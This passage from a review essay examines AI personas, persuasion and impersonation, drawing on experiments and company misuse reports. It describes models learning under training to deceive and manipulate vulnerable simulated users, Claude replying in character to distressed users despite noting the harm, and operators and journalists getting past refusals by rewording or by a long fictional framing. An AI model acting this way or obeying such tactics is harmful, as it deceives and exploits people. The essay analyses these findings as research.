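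Some research also doesn't need an accurate simulated population. UserLM-8b exposed weaknesses in an assistant without representing any particular population, and Suchecki and Florès consider synthetic respondents good enough for trying out questionnaires and comparing broad groups. Current methods are already good enough for misuse, and they fall short mainly for research that has to measure something, such as the share of people who hold a view or how much opinion varies within a group.

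Better simulations would help with those measurements, but they would also make large-scale fraud harder to detect by removing the uniformity that can reveal it. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes an attempt to make simulated publics more varied, and its ethics statement warns that people could present synthetic answers as genuine public opinion or use simulated audiences to test manipulative messages.

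## Experiments on people: personas, persuasion and passing as human

A persuader can use a model to rehearse messages on a simulated audience, to play a character, as when a scammer's chatbot poses as a lonely engineer, or to tailor arguments to the listener, perhaps by stressing heating bills to a pensioner. Debates about AI persuasion often fail to distinguish these uses, although they draw on different research. Methods for keeping a model in character mainly help with impersonation. Tailoring depends on information about the listener, and rehearsal depends on simulated listeners who react as real ones would.

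In experiments on people, giving a model a persona has made it much easier to mistake for a human, but tailoring political messages to the listener has made them only a little more persuasive. The best evidence that rehearsal works comes from a practice target built from tens of thousands of real conversations.

### The same model with and without a persona

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) used an easier version with one conversation partner. After five minutes, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people.

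The same two researchers then ran Turing's original version for *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness, each lasting up to five minutes.

Two of the models, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B, were each tested with two instructions. The plain instruction told the model to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that it was human, and gave background such as the rules and recent news. The persona instruction added a character, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked each machine as the human, including ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

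| Machine witness | All games | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |

A machine indistinguishable from a person would win half its games. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate to well over half, so interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. Without the persona, students could usually tell both models from people, but Prolific participants could not do so reliably.

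In a Turing test, interrogators can pick a machine as the human more often than they pick real people, because they compare each witness with their own idea of how humans and chatbots write. Some picked ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have been picked as often as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play a 19-year-old who uses slang.

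The persona instruction changes both who the model claims to be and how it writes, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Style probably mattered a good deal, since interrogators cited it most often as the reason for their verdicts. The researchers had also picked this persona because it performed best in a preliminary trial of five instructions and seven models, so an average persona would presumably help less. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that requires. The paper's supplement prints the full instructions, so readers do not have to work this out themselves.

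The researchers ran 396 more games of 15 minutes each to find out whether longer conversations would expose the models. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5, which won 59% of its games with the same persona. Llama won 56% and ELIZA 17%. The researchers did not test GPT-5 or Llama without the persona, so how much it helped in the 15-minute games is unknown.

Familiarity with chatbots did not make interrogators more accurate. Most interrogators made small talk. The few who typed nonsense or tried well-known jailbreak phrases did best, though they may have been better interrogators anyway.

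These games provide little evidence about persona consistency. The five-minute games had a median length of eight messages, which gives a character hardly any time to drift or contradict itself. They show that a suitable persona helps and that a written instruction was enough to create one, but not how much an impostor would gain from the training methods that keep a persona stable.

### A week with a false friend

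In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer has to keep up an act for weeks, building a friendship or romance through messages before steering the victim towards a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) imitated the friendship stage with volunteers, mostly from a university community, who believed they were in a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, one a person and the other a language model, for at least 15 minutes a day per partner. Of the 32 volunteers who started, 22 finished.

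The volunteers reported more trust in the model than in the human partners overall (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection, and was not statistically significant for perceived reliability or on a scale of online trust. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model persuaded ten people (46%) and the human partners persuaded four (18%).

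That comparison is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The model recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle app, each with a different excuse, so some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app itself. The human partners were also university staff with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that practised scammers would probably do better. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

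Attentiveness explains the model's advantage better than its persona does. One volunteer called the model "a very good listener", and another found its company "almost addictive". The human partners had similar characters and followed a similar seven-day plan, so the persona does not explain the difference. The warm manner that makes assistants poor simulated patients is useful to a scammer posing as a friend. Scammers may therefore need persona research less for this kind of fraud than medical schools need it for simulating patients.

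The model also had some bad lapses. It forgot a volunteer's name and introduced itself a second time, but people accepted excuses such as being forgetful that day. A few suspected that their partner was an AI, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them convinced themselves otherwise.

After the researchers revealed that one partner had been a model, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, but hindsight alone cannot make 20 people right, so the conversations must have contained usable clues that the volunteers had explained away. The interrogators in the Turing test knew from the start that one witness was a machine, and still picked the wrong one in most games against GPT-4.5. A week of messages evidently gives people more clues than a five-minute conversation, as long as something prompts them to look.

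Asking the partner outright did not help, because a single sentence of instruction stopped the models from disclosing that they were AI. In a separate test, the researchers asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 five direct questions, repeating each question 20 times per model, and none of the 300 replies disclosed it.

Automatic filters had trouble for a different reason. Friendly conversation contains nothing obviously harmful. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of artificial tax-scam dialogues but only 2% of artificial romance-baiting ones, and all of the romance-baiting flags were false alarms about innocent messages.

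Gressel and colleagues told Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about these weaknesses in August 2025, before publication. They withheld the agent's code and instructions, though verified researchers can request the code. Jones and Bergen did publish their persona instruction, which was much simpler and which a competent impostor could write in an afternoon.

### Testing consistency itself

Neither experiment varied how consistently the model kept to its character. To do that, researchers could give two groups of volunteers the same model with the same character and writing style, but in one group have it contradict the character's life story at a fixed rate, say once every 30 messages. Any difference in trust or suspicion between the groups would then be due to consistency.

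The forgiven lapses suggest that occasional contradictions would do an impostor little harm over a week. This is weak evidence, because the lapses were accidental and the people who forgave them had agreed to keep talking every day. Real people also contradict themselves sometimes, as they did in *PICON*. Consistency probably matters more to an impostor who has to keep a story straight for months, or whose victim has a suspicious relative.

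In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, participants chatted with two versions of GPT-4 that played different characters. In one experiment the model imitated either an anxious or a calm person, and in another an extrovert or an introvert. According to the title, people's sense of affiliation depends on the traits they share with the model. If that holds outside the experiment, an impostor could build affiliation by tailoring the persona to the victim's traits.

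### Fitting the message to the listener

Personalisation usually means only that the model receives facts about the listener and adapts its arguments. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), a preprint, reports an early experiment in which 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. Some of the debaters, human and machine, had personal information about their opponent. The odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.7% higher when they faced GPT-4 with that information than when they faced a human without it. When GPT-4 lacked the information, the odds were 21.3% higher than with the same human baseline, a difference that was not statistically significant.

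An 81.7% increase in odds means a smaller percentage increase in the number of people who agree. Suppose 40 out of 100 people would move to a given level of agreement after debating a person. The odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.817 gives 1.21, or about 55 people. The 21.3% increase without personalisation would give about 45 people, so on these assumptions personalisation accounts for about ten of the fifteen extra people.

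However, each condition had only 150 debates, and the 95% confidence interval for the larger figure runs from 26.3% to 161.4%. That figure also comes from a comparison with human debaters, so one significant and one non-significant result do not establish that personalised and ordinary GPT-4 differ.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had a far larger sample. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults from Prolific discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

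The researchers tried personalisation in several ways. They gave the model the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it, or trained the model on conversations with details such as age, gender and party attached. In a further version, a second model used the same information to choose between possible replies. Over all these methods, personalisation added 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Without it, the average effect was 8.5 points, as Hackenburg and colleagues report in the version accepted for publication, so personalisation supplied about 5% of the total:

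$$\frac{0.43}{8.5 + 0.43} \approx 0.048$$

No single method added more than a point. Several other changes mattered more.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Personalising the argument | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Instructing the model to give facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | 2.29 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |
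| Holding a conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of reading its 200-word message | 3.60 |

The most persuasive models made many checkable claims in their replies, and many of those claims were false. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, because telling a large Llama model to invent facts reduced its accuracy without increasing its persuasiveness.

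Other work also suggests that tailoring the message adds little. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary, reports that Lin and colleagues detected no gain from tailoring in their experiments with political chatbots. The chatbots could still persuade people. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe one of the experiments, in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

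The larger samples deserve more weight than the 820 debates, at least for political argument. They weaken the claim that detailed profiles of individuals would let a model talk people into almost anything. But they don't show how dangerous a false identity is, because Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training, its strategy and its knowledge of the listener, but not who the model claimed to be. The policy discussions, which averaged nine minutes, are also not much like a friendship, in which remembering that someone's mother is ill may matter more than knowing their party.

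A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so the participants were not just giving polite answers. But they were paid and had signed up to answer questions. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through long, fact-filled political conversations in ordinary life, which would make the effect of a real campaign smaller. A change in someone's rating on a scale also may not change their vote.

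### Rehearsing on a predicted listener

The same experiments contain a version of rehearsal. Hackenburg and colleagues took 56,283 conversations between GPT-4o and real participants and trained a second model to predict how far a reply would change the listener's mind. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction:

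$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_k\}} R(h, y)$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $y_1$ to $y_k$ are the drafts and $R$ is the predicted change of mind. If three drafts have predictions of 4, 7 and 5 points, the participant sees only the second.

Choosing replies this way also worked on real people, adding 2.32 points to the 7.3-point effect of open models. A small Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect.

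For commercial models, choosing between drafts added only 0.63 points to an effect of 9.8. The researchers suspect that these models' drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. A simple calculation shows why that could be so. Suppose the true effects of the drafts follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the predictions correlate with them at $\rho$. The expected gain from choosing the best-looking of $k$ drafts, compared with choosing at random, is

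$$G = \rho\,\sigma\,e_k$$

where $e_k$ is the average height of the largest of $k$ draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.63 for 12 draws. If the drafts vary by 2 points and the correlation is 0.5, the gain is 1.63 points. Halving the variation halves the gain. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 leaves a gain of 0.65 points, so even a poor predictor is of some use to a persuader who can write drafts for almost nothing.

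The predictor in these experiments scored each reply and did not play a persona. Training it required tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Persona research might lower the cost of persuasion by producing user simulators good enough to replace those participants. A campaign could then test thousands of messages overnight without paying anyone or showing the discarded ones to the public.

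How well that would work depends on $\rho$, and the known faults of simulated people could keep it low. If simulated patients cheer up too easily, a message that succeeds with them may fail with a real patient. If simulated respondents are too typical of their groups, rehearsal will miss what might persuade people who differ from their group. More faithful simulations would correct both faults, which would help both a charity testing health advice and a fraudster.

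### When a model learns to manipulate its practice users

Training with simulated users can also teach a model to manipulate when nobody intended it, as with the tutor that talked its simulated student into an easier way of learning. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models by reinforcement learning on simulated users' feedback, which stood in for the thumbs-up that real users give a chatbot. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get better ratings.

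When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. The incentive is easy to work out. Suppose a manipulative reply gains one point of approval from a vulnerable user and loses one from anybody else, compared with an honest reply. Manipulating everyone would change the average rating by

$$0.02 \times 1 - 0.98 \times 1 = -0.96$$

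whereas manipulating only the vulnerable users would raise it by 0.02. Training therefore favours a model that can tell the two groups apart, however small the vulnerable group is.

Such behaviour is hard to catch with spot checks. An auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance ($0.98^{50}$) of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Including vulnerable personas in the tests would be more reliable, which is a defensive use of good user simulation.

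Williams and Carroll's results show what training on user approval can reward. The vulnerable users were simulated and reacted as they were designed to, so the results do not measure how many real people would fall for the same tactics. Measuring that would require exposing real people to the trained model, which is hard to justify if the model has learned to exploit the vulnerable. A safer test would use harmless messages. Researchers could ask simulated users to choose the best of ten appeals to get a flu vaccination, then randomly assign real people to read the chosen appeal or one of the others.

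### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

University of Zurich researchers tested invented characters on people who had not agreed to take part. Over four months, their bots posted 1,783 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum whose members invite others to argue against their opinions, The Decoder reports. The bots' identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The researchers also tailored some comments to what they could infer about the person reading them.

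The forum's members had not consented, but the models were told in their instructions that the members had. iAfrica quotes the claim that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", which came with a suggestion to disregard ethical concerns.

In a draft, the researchers reported that the AI comments were three to six times as likely as human ones to lead someone to mark their view as changed. The personalised version had the highest rate, at 18%. The researchers also wrote that members never raised concerns that an AI might have written the comments.

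These claims are hard to assess. The comparison with ordinary forum comments was not randomised, so the bots and the human commenters may have replied to different posts at different times. The bots could also combine a false identity with a tailored argument, so their success doesn't show which of the two helped. The personalised version scored highest, but that ranking doesn't show how large its lead was. Members who suspected a bot may also have ignored the comment without complaining. Still, this is the only experiment here in which people met the personas in their ordinary lives, without being paid or asked by a researcher to keep talking.

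The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and filed a complaint with the university. A university spokeswoman told *The Washington Post* that an ethics committee had reviewed the project the year before (Ho, 2025). The university told 404 Media that the committee had called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its advice was not binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, published in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, criticises the researchers for going beyond the values-based arguments that the committee had approved.

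The committee issued a formal warning, though the university defended the study. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish, so their figures have not received the scrutiny that publication would have brought.

The moderators told Retraction Watch that persuasion could be studied without experimenting on people who had not consented, as OpenAI had done by testing its models on a downloaded copy of the same forum (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Researchers cannot use old posts to test whether a false identity would go unnoticed in a live discussion. But Gressel and colleagues investigated a similar deception with volunteers who knew they were in a study. They screened the volunteers for distress beforehand and told them the truth afterwards.

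## Misuse observed outside the laboratory

The main evidence of how fraudsters and governments use AI personas comes from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) in February and other reports in June, August and October.

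The operators in these reports mostly gave written instructions to an ordinary commercial model. Some ran thousands of false identities at once. But in politics, a few invented experts reached a wider audience than the large networks of fake accounts.

### Romance fraud

The largest case is a network of more than 20 dating apps. Anthropic (2026) found that a China-based app studio had advertised the apps as fully human while using Claude to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of at most about 94 per person. By comparison, the five-minute Turing tests had a median length of eight messages.

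Users saw about three AI personas for every real person. The studio paid the real people to do what Claude could not, such as joining live video calls and following users on social media. It instructed Claude never to disclose that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed sequence of stages. The studio's software also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

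Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and nothing in the conversations showed that users believed the persona was human or that they were paying to send messages. In a few exchanges, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still replied in character.

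This case is the best evidence from outside the laboratory that a consistent persona is useful to a fraudster. However, the studio still needed real people to prove that its personas physically existed. It also owned the apps, so its fake accounts did not have to pass another company's checks. Anthropic gives no figure for what users lost and does not say exactly how it found the network.

In the scam that OpenAI calls Operation Date Bait, workers who were very likely in Cambodia advertised a dating service to Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent the men to Telegram, where human workers using ChatGPT and automated replies continued the conversation. The receptionist then passed each man to a "mentor", who pressed him to pay for a series of tasks, such as putting down a hotel deposit. The scammers called the last and largest demand the "kill".

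Because the victim moves from one character to the next, no single persona has to stay consistent for the whole scam. Methods that prevent persona drift would therefore help this operation less than they would help a lone impostor. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

Another group, also very likely in Cambodia, posed as at least six law firms and offered to recover money people had lost to earlier scams. It used ChatGPT most often to translate messages, sometimes asking it to sound like a lawyer. It also used OpenAI's models to make a fake bar association membership card. The scammers were careless about consistency, since some of their invented lawyers worked for several of the firms at once. The FBI and at least one real firm they impersonated have warned the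 public.

### Political identities

Both companies rate political operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One content stays within one community on one platform. Category Two operations in these reports used several platforms but reached no real audience beyond their own accounts. In Category Four, mainstream media carried the content. The table shows five operations in which false identities played a large part. Anthropic reported those that used Claude, and OpenAI reported the one that used ChatGPT.

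| Operator | Model | False identities | Reach | How the company found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, targeting Malaysian voters | Claude | About 1,000 X accounts | Category Two | Internal detection |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Claude | More than 250 commenting accounts, and about 70 news sites with invented journalists | Category Two | Continuing investigations in the region |
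| People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Claude | A copy of one real activist, and networks of Instagram accounts | Category Two | Internal investigation |
| A user linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Claude | About 300 social media accounts, and a copy of a real Swiss organisation | Category Three | Internal investigation |
| A user probably in Russia, writing about Africa | ChatGPT | An invented academic, and Facebook pages posing as news outlets | Low Category Four | A lead from Meta |

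The invented academic was "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly held a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 online articles under this name but no credible evidence that he exists, and his photograph also appears on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. The persona needed only a name, a picture and a short biography, because readers of a newspaper column cannot question its author. Its success shows that editors did not check who he was, but is little evidence of how well a model can stay in character.

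An even more successful identity depended mainly on people. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian group that appeared to control a research centre in Latin America through a fake persona called Mia Clark. This was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted and rated Category Five, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The centre's local employees did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of what the centre published appeared to be their own research. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for a superior.

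NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that, among the campaigns OpenAI compared, including the Iranian group's, those that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a fake think tank that listed famous experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The operation used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the site and reached only the lower end of Category Three.

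One Russian operator's tweets were close to an unintended experiment on what makes a post spread. The operator had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and six X accounts posted one each. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI reasonably attributes the difference to the accounts' followings. A better persona might help an account gain followers over time, but it would not give a new account a large audience immediately.

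Role fidelity mattered most in the case of the copied activist. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 of the man's Telegram posts to learn his style, told it in Persian that it was now him, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise an AI was involved. The operators also analysed about 52,000 archived messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

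Category Two understates how serious this was. The scale measures how widely content spreads, but a private conversation can get a dissident to reveal something dangerous without spreading at all. The scale also does not measure persuasion, so an operation in a high category may not have changed anyone's mind.

### Roles and pretexts given to the model

Operators also give the model personas that only they will see. The user linked to the Emirates had Claude act as an assistant called "Deadshot", and in hundreds of sessions a file of standing instructions repeated the mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood. In an operation aligned with the Chinese government, a user working in Chinese tried to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghur fighters. Claude played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the deceptive messages for dialect, military vocabulary and psychological effect.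 A Chinese state security office wrote a manual for its staff that included a prompt telling Claude to play an intelligence analyst serving the state.

These roles resemble role-play attacks, but Anthropic does not report that they caused Claude to comply. The roles may just have been a convenient way to ask for a certain tone or kind of expertise. To find out, investigators would have to repeat the requests without the roles and compare the refusals. Claude declined some requests in the Syrian case, including requests to create fake personas on a large scale.

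Users can also get a model to help with misuse through a false pretext, without asking it to play a character. The operator of the Malaysian platform presented it as a tool against disinformation. When Claude objected to a request, the operator proposed more innocent wording and went on building the same capability. In another operation, a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic had Claude score radio staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude flagged this, the user kept the criterion but gave it a neutral name. Training a model to resist villainous characters would not stop either tactic.

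### Why swarms might be different

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that AI makes a new kind of influence campaign possible. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep their identities and memories over time and pursue shared goals while varying what they write. The agents adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work on several platforms.

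On Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. People had to write and schedule the posts, which limited how quickly the agency could try new approaches. Such networks also tend to get caught, because detectors look for accounts that behave too much alike. LKM's websites, for example, published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another.

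Agents with separate memories and styles would be harder to link to one another. They could join a community and take part in its ordinary conversations for months before pushing a message. They could also test many versions of that message and spread the ones that worked. Above all, they could look like many independent people who agree. Schroeder and colleagues point out that people often adjust their opinions to what others seem to believe, and that a crowd's judgement is only reliable when its members judge independently.

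A standard formula shows how much independence matters. If each pair among $n$ opinions has a correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as informative as the average of this many independent opinions:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If the opinions of 200 accounts have a correlation of 0.5, the accounts count as about 2 independent ones. If one operator decides what all the accounts argue, the correlation is close to 1 and they count as one. The connection was fairly easy to see in old botnets because the accounts repeated the same text. Agents that vary their wording hide the correlation without reducing it, so a reader might mistake one opinion for 200.

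The argument is plausible, but most of it concerns what swarms could do. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms are designed and moderated. The hardest step may be acquiring an audience. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described Chinese operators who wrote plans for trustworthy "daily life" personas that would build a presence on Facebook before spreading political messages. The operators also posed as Americans and as Chinese immigrants in the United States. OpenAI rated the activity Category One, and most of the posts it found had little or no visible engagement.

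A later paper with the same lead author is more cautious about the present. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), which examines the risks for Africa, finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. It distinguishes such swarms from AI-assisted writing and from networks of personas that people manage centrally. Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed teams to come first, with people supplying local knowledge, credibility and access to accounts, and models supplying volume, translation and help with keeping up personas.

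The company reports fit that expectation. LKM used Claude mainly to write and rewrite articles. The Malaysian platform managed its thousand accounts from a central dashboard. The MEK-linked operation came closer to a swarm, because its shared agent kept long-term memory files and could produce content without a person directing each session. A committee still approved the work, however. The dating apps had more autonomous personas than any of the political operations, but Anthropic does not report that those personas worked together, and they were used to sell messages rather than to spread opinions.

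A successful swarm would be hard to detect, so the lack of evidence does not rule one out. The Africa paper makes the question easier to test by listing what investigators would need to find: several agents that have lasting roles, coordinate, adapt and divide tasks among themselves. A thousand accounts posting on one person's schedule would not qualify, even if each sounded human.

### A plan for an election

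*Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an October 2026 test in which the news site Transformer got Claude Opus 4.6 to write an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting in the midterm elections. The plan called for 135 convincing TikTok personas and 3,000 more accounts that would post up to 9,000 comments a day. It named Detroit, Atlanta and Las Vegas as targets and included sample posts, staffing needs and an estimate of the risk of detection.

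The conversation began with an alternative history in which Iceland was technologically advanced. Over several days and nearly 50,000 words, it moved on to modern American elections and increasingly detailed fictional accounts of foreign interference. Transformer learned of the method from an anonymous source, then got a similar result on a separate account. It withheld the exact prompts.

The test shows a weakness in one model's refusals. Nobody created the accounts, so it isn't evidence that the plan would work. Writing 9,000 comments a day, about three per account, is also probably easier than registering 3,135 accounts and stopping TikTok from removing them. Opus 4.6 was not Anthropic's newest model at the time, though paying customers could still use it. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations about influence operations, the newer Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time.

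Running an influence campaign is harder for a model than describing one. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a digest of Anthropic's tests on its Mythos Preview model, reports that the model needed substantial human direction for most steps. It could not effectively manage personas and networks by itself or carry out social engineering on a large scale. The fully trained version refused from the start, so the tests that found these limits must have used a version with less safety training. More recent models may need less help.

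### Companions that are openly artificial

Some personas hurt people without deceiving anyone about what they are. *No One Is Like This* (Cole, November 2026) describes how Vanniall, an adult performer, tested Meta's Muse. Some of her fans had told her that they used chatbots to practise talking to her. She posed as a fan and asked Muse to play her at a convention.

Muse agreed to the role but refused to play a Vanniall who never said no, on the grounds that she was a real person who had not consented. It did, however, create a "fictional" version indistinguishable from her, who accepted and escalated every sexual advance. The scene closely resembled a real incident in which a fan grabbed Vanniall and let go only when she threatened to call security.

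The user knows that the character is artificial, so an "AI" label would not prevent the harm. The performer loses control over how a product portrays her, and a fan may learn to expect that she will not object. Greater role fidelity could make both problems worse, because with a closer likeness a fan could more easily mistake the character's consent for hers. This was one performer's test. It showed that Muse's protection for real people depended on whether the user called the character real, but not how often such conversations happen or whether they change anyone's behaviour.

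Openly artificial companions can also fail users in distress. The instructions for the dating apps looked like those of a legitimate companion service, and the personas stayed in character with people in acute distress. Telling those users they were talking to an AI would have ended the fraud without making the replies any safer. A companion app therefore needs a rule for when the model should drop the character, and training that rewards only consistency would discourage the model from dropping it.

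### Did operators rely on persona research?

None of these cases shows an operator using a published method for making personas more consistent. The dating studio wrote an instruction, the MEK-linked group supplied a man's old posts, and the user linked to the Emirates reused a file. Customers of Claude and ChatGPT cannot use methods that require steering a model's activations.

Some of the techniques resemble those in published research. The memory files in the MEK-linked operation serve a similar purpose to the experience log that Park and colleagues gave their game characters in 2023. But many ordinary AI agents also keep notes between sessions, so the similarity does not show that the operators borrowed the idea. Operators seem to learn at least partly from one another. Anthropic found one preparing a course on the workflow, as well as the Chinese office that wrote its own manual.

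Better evidence of a link would be a paper's code, training data or distinctive wording in an operator's files, or a released research model on an operator's computer. Investigators sometimes see operators' files. In Bangladesh, Anthropic traced invented news to a program named "fake_news_3.py". If operators were feeding persona researchers' code into Claude, one might expect Anthropic to have noticed at least one example.

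Operators who run open models on their own computers would mostly escape this kind of scrutiny, because they don't need to send anything to Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenAI learned of one such effort by chance, when a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations" that involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on local machines. Schroeder and colleagues note in the Africa paper that small open models can now write short political posts in character more cheaply, though nobody has tested them in a real campaign. Persona research would be most useful to operators like these, whose use of it the companies are least likely to see.

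Research might also have helped indirectly, if developers used it to make their commercial models better at role-play. In that case, an operator who writes one paragraph of instructions benefits from the research without having read it. The reports do not compare models trained with and without such methods, so they cannot show whether the research helped in this way.

### Why the reports cannot give a rate of misuse

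Anthropic writes that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The number of cases in a report, $R$, therefore depends on two things besides the true number of operations, $M$:

$$R = M \times d \times s$$

Anthropic's September report describes nine influence operations. Estimating the total requires knowing the share of operations that the company detects and the share of those that it decides to publish. If it detected half of all such operations and published half of those, there were 36. If it detected one in twenty and published one in ten of those, there were 1,800. Neither share is public, so a longer report next year could mean more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

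Detection also depends on who is looking for misuse. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an operation in Kenya, and outside researchers who track the Wagner Group alerted Anthropic to the one in the Central African Republic. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Google's own Gemini and of other companies' tools, so adding up the companies' cases could count some operations twice.

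Refusals can also distort the count. In October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, carried out without ChatGPT. A fall in misuse at one company may therefore mean only that operators have moved to another model.

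The companies also have an interest in how readers see these threats. OpenAI's June report concerns Chinese operations that attacked American data centres and OpenAI itself, and it presents the company's work as part of a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI. This interest may affect which cases OpenAI publishes, though it does not make the findings false.

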